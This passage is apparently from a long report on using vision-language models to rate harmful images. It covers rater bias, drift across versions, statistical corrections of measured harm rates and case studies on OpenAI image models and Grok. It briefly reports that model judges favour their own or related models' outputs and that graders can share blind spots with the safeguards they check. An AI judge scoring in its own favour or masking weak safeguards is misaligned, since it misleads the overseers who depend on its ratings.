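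Neither test used current VLMs. A developer can easily test one by generating the same scenes as photographs, paintings and cartoons and comparing its ratings, but first has to define in its policy whether style should affect the rating.

Whether a rating policy is right may also depend on local standards. Abeba Birhane, who studies large image datasets, told the Guardian that there is no "single uncontested definition of raciness". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that people from a more conservative culture might have labeled the training images. That would make a classifier look biased in the US or Europe even if it had learned its labels perfectly.

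A developer could write separate rules for each country and use Song and colleagues' paired test to check that a rater follows them. The reference labels should come from people who know the local taboos.

### Biases of the rating task

Some biases come from the rating task. Most of the evidence concerns ratings of text, and it may not apply to ratings of image harm.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave VLMs a picture, a question about it and two answers, and asked which answer was better. The models tended to choose the more informative answer, even when it contradicted the picture. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when people preferred the other. Making the answers about equally long narrowed this 59-point gap to 45 points, so length explains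 only part of the gap.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The same check would also be useful for a harm rater that sees the user's prompt. If its ratings hardly change without the image, it is mostly rating the prompt.

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, in which the model corrects both answers against the picture, merges them into one and compares the originals with the result. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%, but the extra pass roughly doubled the time in a test on another model. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose correctly only 45.3% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong. A harm rater usually has no competing answers to correct, so BIRCH wouldn't apply directly. The closest equivalent would be to have the rater describe the image before it sees the prompt.

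A persona in the prompt can also shift ratings. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) asked VLMs whether streets looked safe. When the prompt told them to answer as a woman, the share of the same photos they called unsafe rose by about 7 percentage points or more. The study measured perceived street safety rather than image harm, but its result is a reason to keep personas out of a policy rater's instructions unless the developer wants to estimate how different people would react.

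Models may also prefer the output of related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. To separate preference from quality, they adjusted for some models giving higher scores overall, then compared each model's score for its own captions with the other models' scores for those captions.

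All 12 models scored their own captions higher than average, and some preferred captions from models in the same family. The measure shows how far the score a model gives its own captions stands out from the other models' scores, not how many points the preference adds. If the other models agree closely, even a small preference looks large.

Results are mixed on whether models favor text replies from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to replies from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models didn't. *CAREBench* (2026) is closer to harm rating because it tests how safely language models respond in matters of child safety. It found no strong preference of this kind.

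Koyama et al. and *CAREBench* both recommend combining several models. In the caption test, a weighted combination reduced the preference without losing accuracy. In *CAREBench*, a weighted combination agreed better with human labels (kappa 0.55) than a simple average did (0.50). Combining models helps less if they are related or miss the same harms.

A model that prefers well-written captions from a related model may not excuse harmful images from a related generator. To test this, a developer could collect harmful and harmless images from its own generator and from competitors', have policy raters label them without knowing which generator made which, and compare the model's sensitivity and specificity for each generator. The sets should contain similar kinds of harm, because any rater will look lenient on a generator whose violations are mostly borderline.

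## Do the ratings stay the same over time?

A developer that rates the cooking-school poster today and again in six months may get two different answers. Four kinds of change can cause this:

| What changes | Example | Noise or drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same model gets the same image and prompt twice and answers "safe" once and "unsafe" once | Noise |
| Wording or order of the input | The policy lists the exception for teaching before the rule on wounds | Noise if the order varies at random; drift if the developer switches to a new order and keeps it |
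| The rater model | The provider replaces the model with a newer one | Drift |
| The policy or the images | The policy bars all wounds, or a new generator draws them more realistically | Drift |

Averaging many ratings reduces noise but not drift. Drift is sometimes appropriate. If the policy changes so that the poster breaks it, a good rater should change its answer.

### Running the same test twice

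Developers can reduce random variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which limits how much chance affects its choice of words. For some models, this removes the variation entirely. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), three open VLMs gave identical results every time they sorted 625 images by subject. GPT-4o's accuracy still varied over 31 runs, though only by about 0.2 percentage points.

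Models that run on a provider's servers can vary more. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four commercial models compare pairs of written answers ten times at temperature zero. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the model and the test. A likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that servers process many users' requests together. This can affect how numbers are rounded and change the verdict when the decision is close.

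Most of the variation seems to occur in close decisions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model that graded written answers changed about 3% of its verdicts on one test over five runs. Every change involved an answer whose average score was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. Vaguer tasks can produce much more variation. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items in a test of chatbot replies.

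Song and colleagues repeated their test of whether image raters follow a changed policy. Each rater's overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points. ShieldGemma 2 was right only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, but its accuracy varied by no more than 0.1 points between runs, so a developer who looked only at repeatability would have rated it among the best.

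Random variation usually matters less for a total than for a single image. Suppose 100 of the 3,112 images in a release test are so borderline that the rater flags each one half the time. The number of flagged images will typically vary by about five from run to run, or 0.16% of the test. That is small compared with the 685 images that OpenAI's grader marked as violating, but it could matter for a result based on a few dozen images.

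### Ten votes on each image

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments removes most random variation, but it can't correct an error that the rater makes nearly every time. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful, and 20 of those show an extremist symbol that the rater doesn't recognize. The rater judges each image ten times, and an image counts as harmful if at least six judgments flag it. The vote would probably still miss most of those 20 images.

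| Images | Number | Chance that one judgment flags the image | Expected errors with one judgment | Expected errors with ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, easy to recognize | 80 | 90% | 8 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, with the unfamiliar symbol | 20 | 5% | 19 | 20 |
| Harmless | 900 | 2% | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 45 | 20 |

Voting removes more than half of the errors and makes the result very steady. With one judgment per image, the rater flags about 91 images, give or take five. With ten votes per image, it flags 79 or 80 in almost every run. But it misses all 20 images with the symbol every time, including the one that a single judgment would have caught by chance.

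The measured harm rate also becomes less accurate, falling from 9.1% to 8.0% when the true rate is 10%. With single judgments, false alarms had offset some of the misses.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found the same pattern when 12 language models graded school essays. One or two gradings were enough for a reproducible score, but on three of four sets of essays, even the best model was less accurate than a second trained person. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated grading makes a biased estimate more precise.

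Much of the variation in that study came from the temperature setting, which Sunkavalli deliberately left above zero. Voting therefore partly removes randomness that the developer added. At temperature zero, ten votes may be nearly identical and add little information for the extra cost.

A developer can still use the split between votes, by having a person review images that split six to four. But this will miss most images with the unfamiliar symbol, because they get at most one vote.

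### Wording and order

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the question still means almost the same thing. *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2025) used six prompts to ask whether images were real or generated, and GPT-4o gave conflicting answers on 22.31% of the images. The prompts directed it to different aspects of the image, so some of the conflicts came from what it examined as well as from the wording.

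The order of the input can matter too. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave VLMs a prompt and three or four generated images and asked them to choose the best one, not to rate harm. Seo showed each set in three different orders, for 300 prompts, and compared the choices with people's ratings of how well each image matched its prompt.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the first image shown (chance: 27.8%) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
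| Changed its choice when the order changed | 59.7% of prompts | 43.0% of prompts |
| Average gain over a random choice | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Gain on prompts where the three choices differed | −0.030 | 0.068 |

The 4-billion-parameter model strongly preferred whichever image came first. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost no such preference, but reordering the images still changed its choice on 43% of prompts.

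Seo also tested a filter that kept a choice only if the model made it in all three orders. This helped the smaller model, whose rejected choices were worse than random. With the larger model, the filter mostly threw away good choices. Another filter, which kept the smaller model's choices only when a weaker model agreed, made the results worse. Those two models both preferred early positions, so they often agreed for a reason unrelated to the images. A developer who discards a harm rater's unstable ratings, or sends them to people, would need to retest that rule after changing the rater.

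A harm rater usually sees one image at a time, so image order doesn't affect its ratings, but the order of the rules in its policy might. Song and colleagues shuffled the rules and their labels while training their raters, to stop the raters from relying on position. This raised the average F1 of the larger rater by 7.2 points and of the smaller one by 1.2. They didn't measure how often reordering the rules changes a rating. A developer could measure this by having the rater judge a few hundred images several times, with the rules in a different order each time.

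If the results vary, a developer can average them over several orders or wordings, which treats the variation as noise. In Seo's test, a vote over the three orders raised the smaller model's gain from 0.039 to 0.065. Using one fixed prompt makes the ratings look steadier only because the developer doesn't see how they would change with other prompts.

### When the rater changes

A developer may deliberately switch to a new rater, or the provider may change the existing one without notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of provider change. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can happen without a change to the model name that the developer's software uses.

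No public study seems to have sent the same harmful images to successive versions of an image moderation service and compared the ratings. The closest evidence comes from services that label what is in a picture. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019) found that one service changed its top label for 16.19% of images in one collection and 5.85% in another. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) reports that some confidence scores also changed enough to cross a decision threshold.

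*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) tracked commercial services for images, speech and text between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Google's image service got 1% worse on one dataset and 3.7% better on another. Overall accuracy also hid many changes to individual answers. IBM's speech service became 4 percentage points more accurate in a year, but 20.6% of its answers changed, probably because the update fixed some mistakes and introduced others.

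Studies of moderation have mostly used text. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the same Wikipedia articles to OpenAI's moderation service and to three language models. They found unannounced changes, such as a rise in August 2025 in how often GPT-4.1 refused to repeat articles related to Israel. OpenAI's service can also check images, but Dai and colleagues sent it only text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes Pozzobon's 2023 study of Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The API's scores changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models being tested.

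Language models that grade text provide more detailed, though indirect, evidence. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays:

| Change of model | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

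The newer model was more lenient in two cases and stricter in three. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, sometimes improving.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer models score research proposals. With the updated version of Mistral Small, 93% of the scores were the same number. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading its explanations might not have revealed the fault. The same version could still tell good work from bad on a set of computer code.

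An update to an image rater could likewise change its errors for one kind of harm but not others. None of these studies shows how large such changes are for harmful images.

### When the policy or the images change

When the policy changes, reference labels that were correct when people made them may become wrong. Policy raters have to relabel the images that the new rule affects. Otherwise, a model that correctly follows the new policy will seem less accurate than before.

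A rater's accuracy can change when it rates new images, even if the rater and the policy stay the same. For example, two generators might both produce harmful images 10% of the time. If the rater detects 90% of the old generator's harmful images but only 70% of the new one's, the measured rate falls from 9% to 7% (ignoring false alarms). The new generator looks safer only because its harmful images are harder to recognize.

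The strongest evidence for this effect comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit software. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) compared the verdicts of three fixed judges with the results of software tests. The judges' error rates depended on which agent had written the code. More capable agents solved more problems, but when their code failed, the judges were more likely to accept it.

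Li then used the judges' error rates on the previous agent to correct their results for a new one. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Correcting with old error rates can therefore make a result less accurate when the judges' errors have changed.

Harmful images may not follow the same pattern. Still, Qu and colleagues found that most classifiers trained on real photos did worse on generated ones, so a new kind of image can affect accuracy. A rater tested on one generator may not work equally well on the next.

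### Two figures for Images 2.0

OpenAI has published two quite different figures for how often Images 2.0 would let a harmful image through. In April 2026, the safeguards missed 27 of 3,112 images in standard mode, or 0.87%. In September, when Images 2.0 was the baseline for Images 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. This doesn't show that Images 2.0 became less safe, because several other things may have changed:

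- **The prompts.** OpenAI describes the September test as a "fixed adversarial test set" but doesn't give its size or say whether it included the April prompts. Harder prompts, or more prompts from the categories where the safeguards do badly, would raise the figure.
- **The rater.** OpenAI based its April labels on ten judgments per image, but it doesn't describe the September grader. A stricter one could label more of the images that passed the safeguards as harmful.
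- **The safety system.** OpenAI described its prompt check as a set of text classifiers in April and as checks by language models in September. It doesn't say which safeguards it used with the baseline.

OpenAI could also have updated the generator or used a different mode. The mode alone probably isn't the reason, since thinking mode let through 0.84% in April, almost the same as standard mode.

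Chance could account for some of the gap, depending on how many prompts the September test used. With 1,000 prompts, the 1.64% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, and chance could plausibly explain the whole gap. With 3,112 prompts, as in April, chance would be unlikely to explain all of it.

It is unclear from the two cards which explanation is right. OpenAI could find out by changing one thing at a time. It could rate the stored April images with the September grader to measure the grader's effect, and run the September safeguards on those images to measure the safety system's effect. Running the April prompts through the September generator, safeguards and grader would show how much the choice of prompts mattered.

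### How to monitor a rater

A developer can detect most of these changes by combining four practices. One is to have the rater regularly judge a fixed set of human-labeled images, often called anchors. The anchors never change, so a new generator can't affect their ratings. If the ratings move by more than chance, the rater or its instructions must have changed (Yitao Li, *Who Drifted*, 2026).

The set of images used to check whether ratings change over time should include ordinary images, as well as harmful and harmless images from each policy category, with plenty of borderline cases. In Zhang and Yang's test of Google's Gemma, the newer version looked much stricter on specially chosen anchors than on a broader set of proposals.

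Serious changes can go undetected with a small anchor set. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five model changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. Yes-or-no ratings carry less information than essay scores. Suppose a rater's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. With 50 harmful anchors, the new version might miss seven images that the old one caught and catch two that the old one missed, which gives p = 0.18 on McNemar's test. With 200 anchors and the same proportions, the counts would be 28 and 8, and p would be about 0.001.

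Checking too often creates false alarms. Yitao Li simulated teams that ran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor rating, and 75% of them got an alarm although nothing had changed. The alternative in *Who Drifted* resembles a series of bets that the rater has changed. Starting from 1, the "wealth" after $n$ anchor ratings is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\bigr)$$

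Here $g_i$ is the gap between the rater's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $q_0$ is the average gap before monitoring began. The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. If the rater starts giving lower harm scores, the wealth tends to grow. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. A matching series of bets detects higher scores, and raising the alarm at 40 instead of 20 keeps the combined risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. In tests on text, the method detected a real change of model in all 60 runs.

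Anchors can't show how well a model rater handles a new generator. To measure that, policy raters need to label a fresh random sample of each new generator's images, including images the model passed, without seeing the model's answers. Combining the model's verdicts with these labels can save only some of the labeling work. When Jiapeng Li compared versions of a coding agent using software-test results for 80 tasks, adding the judges' verdicts shrank the margin of error by only 5%.

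Developers should also pin the rater by requesting one exact version instead of whichever is newest. They should record that version with each result, along with the prompt, policy and settings. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading database queries, labels every score with the judge model and its release month. Its developers replace the judge only if a new one agrees better with experts on all four measures.

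A pinned model's ratings can still vary randomly, and its provider can withdraw it. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became unavailable partway through the study. A developer that can store its own copy of a rater avoids the risk of withdrawal.

Before switching, the developer should run the old and new raters side by side on the anchors and on recent images. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 ratings that leads to one of three responses:

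- If the new rater gives nearly everything the same score, don't use it.
- If it ranks the items differently, by more than the old rater varies between runs, use it to rate all the earlier items again.
- If the ranking is stable and only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

For a harm rater, the last response would usually mean using images with human labels to choose a new threshold. People should also look at the images on which the two raters disagree, since many individual ratings can change while the overall harm rate stays similar.

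To compare generators across releases, a developer has to keep the images from each release test as well as the scores. If the old rater is no longer available, the new one can rate images from both the old and new generators, with a fresh human-labeled sample from each to check its accuracy.

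## How do rating errors change a measured harm rate?

When harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of a measured harm rate. Suppose a model rater flags 3% of a generator's images. If it catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, only about 1.1% of the images are harmful. A developer can correct for these errors by using the rater's sensitivity and specificity, or by having people label a random sample of the images.

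### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful images, $p$ the share that the rater flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The flagged images are the harmful ones that the rater catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

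$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does, gives

$$p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If a rater with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of images as harmful, the true harm rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%. Out of 10,000 images, the rater flags 102 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, and misses 11 harmful ones.

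The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True harm rate if 3% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2% |
| 98% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 0% |
| 96% | −1.2% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80%, with specificity at 98%, only raises the true rate from 1.1% to 1.3%.

The raw rate isn't always too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it is too high when the true rate is below

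$$\frac{1 - Sp}{(1 - Sp) + (1 - Se)}$$

and too low when the true rate is above it. For a rater with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the dividing line is about 17%. The same rater would therefore overstate harm in ordinary use, where few images are harmful, and understate it in a test where provocative prompts make 30% of the images harmful.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, a quantity called Youden's $J$. If $J$ is zero, the rater flags harmful and harmless images equally often, so the share it flags contains no information about the true rate. If $J$ is close to zero, small errors in the correction's inputs become large errors in the corrected rate.

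The result can also be negative, as in the last row of the table. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this often happens in surveys of diseases such as COVID-19. A negative rate may be due to chance, or the rater may make false alarms less often on the test images than on the images used to measure its specificity. Either way, the developer shouldn't report a negative rate as evidence that no images are harmful.

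A rater's sensitivity and specificity can only be estimated. Suppose a rater correctly classifies 490 of 500 images that people labeled harmless and 90 of 100 that they labeled harmful, then flags 300 of 10,000 test images. Treating the estimated specificity of 98% and sensitivity of 90% as exact gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.5% for the true harm rate. That interval is much too narrow, because another set of 500 harmless images could easily have given a specificity of 97% or 99%.

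Including the uncertainty in both error rates gives a variance of approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful images that people labeled. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues use, the interval becomes 0% to 2.4%.

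More than 90% of that uncertainty comes from the 500 harmless images, so rating more test images would hardly help. Labeling 5,000 harmless images would narrow the interval to between 0.6% and 1.7%, if specificity stayed the same. The paper's rule for dividing up the labeling work gives a ratio of about 14 harmless images to every harmful one here.

A developer who uses existing statistical software needs to check which interval it computes. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four standard intervals. Three treat the error rates as known, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's, allows for uncertainty in them but performs poorly. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, and their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained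 it, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error canceled out.

Human labels may be more useful for estimating the harm rate directly than for correcting a model's ratings. If people used the same 600 labels on random images from the test and found seven harmful ones, the interval would be 0.6% to 2.4%, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited model ratings and a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the correction beats direct human labeling only if between about 6% and 94% of the images are harmful. They also tested seven language models as judges of chatbot replies. None was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile on the main benchmark, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier one.

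The main advantage of the correction is that a developer can reuse the error rates for later tests, even if the share of harmful images changes. This works only if the rater is equally accurate on the new images. In Jiapeng Li's test of coding agents, the judges' accuracy did not stay constant.

### Many ratings and a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose it for any study that has many machine predictions and a small number of trusted measurements. For a harm rate, the model rates every image, and people label a random sample. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the human one, and the developer corrects the model's average by that amount:

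$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the model flags an image and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is the same for the human label. The first sum covers the $N$ images without human labels and the second covers the $n$ images with them.

Suppose people label 1,000 of 10,000 images. Among the other 9,000, the model flags 270, or 3.0%. Among the 1,000, it flags 36, but people find only 14 harmful images, 13 of which the model flagged. The model therefore overcounts by 36 − 14 = 22 images in 1,000, or 2.2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate of the harm rate is 3.0% − 2.2% = 0.8%.

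The method makes no assumptions about the model's accuracy, but the human-labeled images must be a random sample of the images under study. If the labeled images come from an older test with a different harm rate, the estimate will usually be biased. The Rogan-Gladen correction can still work in that case.

An inaccurate model can also make the estimate less precise. In this example, the human labels alone give 1.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Adding the model's ratings increases the margin to about 1.0 points, because the 23 false alarms add more noise than the ratings remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the ratings a weight, $\lambda$, chosen from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimator as

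$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased, because the model's average enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel out on average. The best weight in this example is about 0.32:

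$$\hat\theta = 1.4\% + 0.32 \times (3.0\% - 3.6\%) = 1.2\%$$

The margin of error falls to about 0.6 points, roughly what 1,400 human labels would give without the model. This is useful, but the 9,000 model ratings replace only about 400 human labels. A rater with fewer false alarms would replace more.

### When the rater and the safety system miss the same images

If the rater misses a harmful image in a test of safeguards, the effect on the result depends on whether the safeguards catch that image.

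In standard mode, OpenAI's grader marked 685 of 3,112 Images 2.0 test images as violating, and the safeguards missed 27 of those. Suppose the grader raised no false alarms but found only 90% of the violating images. The test would then contain about 761 violating images (685/0.9), including 76 that the grader missed. If the safeguards also missed half of those 76, another 38 violating images would have reached the user, raising the total from 27 to 65, or 2.1% of the test images.

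The result changes a lot with the share of those 76 images that the safeguards catch:

| Share of the 76 images caught | Undetected images | Share of all 3,112 | Sensitivity of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96%, as for the images the grader found | 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 65 | 2.1% | 91.5% |
| None | 103 | 3.3% | 86.5% |

The grader's misses have little effect if the errors are independent, but if the errors are completely shared, the true number of undetected images is almost four times the published number. The 10% and 50% figures are invented.

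The assumption of no false alarms also matters. A grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 24 harmless images in a test of this size. If the safeguards correctly passed all 24, OpenAI would have counted them as undetected violations, and only three of the 27 would be real. The published figure could therefore be too high or too low.

OpenAI's image check and the grader could plausibly make the same errors, because each is a reasoning model and a gap in the policy would affect both.

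There is good evidence that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model judged other models' answers to test questions. It marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake, so models weaker than the judge looked better than they were, especially those from the same provider. A grader could overrate a weak safety system in the same way.

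Choosing a judge from another company may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. More reasoning may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, even at high reasoning effort. These papers are about text, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for images.

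Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the grader's overall sensitivity can't fix this, because the grader may be much less sensitive to the images that the safeguards miss. Methods that estimate error rates from how often models agree don't solve it either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that they typically assume independent errors and fail when models share errors.

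People therefore need to label a random sample of the images that both the grader and the safeguards passed. In the 65-image scenario, 38 violating images are among at most 2,427 that the grader passed. A random sample of 300 would contain about five of them, with a less than 1% chance of containing none.

### How rating errors can reverse a ranking

When a rater's error rates differ between two generators, the safer generator can have the higher measured harm rate. For example, generator B may produce fewer harmful images than generator A but draw ketchup and red paint so realistically that the rater often mistakes them for blood and labels the images harmful.

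| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Rater's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Rater's specificity | 99% | 97% |
| Share flagged | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Corrected with average error rates (90% and 98%) | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Corrected with each generator's own error rates | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The raw rates rank the two generators in the wrong order. Correcting both rates with average error rates slightly widens the gap and cannot restore the right order, because the correction subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same $J$. Only a correction that uses error rates measured separately for each generator restores the right order.

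*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each response was right. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
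| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods selected the wrong model with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ selected the right model but overestimated its lead, and the interval didn't contain the true value.

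The judge was unusually poor in this case. Its $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen's. But a similar problem appeared in mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equally accurate. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the raw judgments put it 4.6 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 8.9 points behind. The difference in $J$ between the models wasn't statistically significant, so a significance test would not have prevented the mistake.

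Rating errors can also distort comparisons of attacks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 6,442 examples and finds that the judges substantially overstate how often attacks on language models succeed. One attack can look stronger than another just because the judges wrongly flag more of its output as harmful.

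Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes results from a model judge report:

- whether the results are raw or corrected, and by which method;
- how many human labels the correction used, and whether they came from each of the models compared;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$, with confidence intervals;
- for a comparison, how much $J$ differs between the models;
- which sources of uncertainty the final interval includes.

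If $J$ is low or differs a lot between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favorable result.

### Three million images from Grok

In January 2026, a model rater produced the main figure in a public controversy over a live image generator. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The center, a nonprofit that studies online hate, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated, and an AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the tool as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and reports that it assessed photorealism, sexual content and the age of the people shown.

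The center reports an F1 of 95% for classifying sexualized images. It describes manual review only for images of children, to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. However, South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson describing the whole sample as "manually reviewed".

The center's table of results gives no margin of error for its estimate of 3 million images. The margin from sampling is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images, but rating errors could matter more. The tool's F1 of 95% limits the size of the error in the total, but not its direction. If all the rating errors were false alarms, the true number would be about 2.7 million, and if they were all misses, it would be about 3.3 million. This range assumes that the tool did as well on the sample as in the accuracy test, and that the reference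 labels in that test were correct.

The total is fairly robust because sexualized images were so common. Images of children were much rarer. The sample contained 101, from which the center estimates about 23,000 overall, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. A false alarm rate of 1% would have added about 200 images to those 101, so the manual review was essential. That review covered only images the tool had picked out, so it couldn't recover any the tool had missed, and the true number could be higher.

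The definition of "sexualized" probably affects the total more than rating errors do. The center counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and didn't assess whether the person had consented or whether the original photo was already sexualized. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the images from a slightly shorter period. The Times counted only images of women, using one model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, and journalists then checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal clothing in about 52% of images. It checked 100 images by hand, which is enough to rule out a large error but not one of five or ten percentage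 points.

A later study found a much lower rate for a narrower kind of harm. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, looked for conversations on X in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. They covered February 19 to March 27, after X had restricted such edits. An open VLM, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations that contained a generated image, or 5.3%. One person reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, which lowered the measured rate to 3.05%.

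Fontana and colleagues give a range of 2.94% to 3.05% for the harm rate, but it reflects only whether they count 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture, not rating errors. They consider missed cases "likely limited" because the model's sensitivity was about 98% on a test sample of 100 flagged and 100 passed conversations. That sample contained one in 26 of the flagged conversations but only one in 474 of the passed ones, so it makes misses look much rarer than they are.

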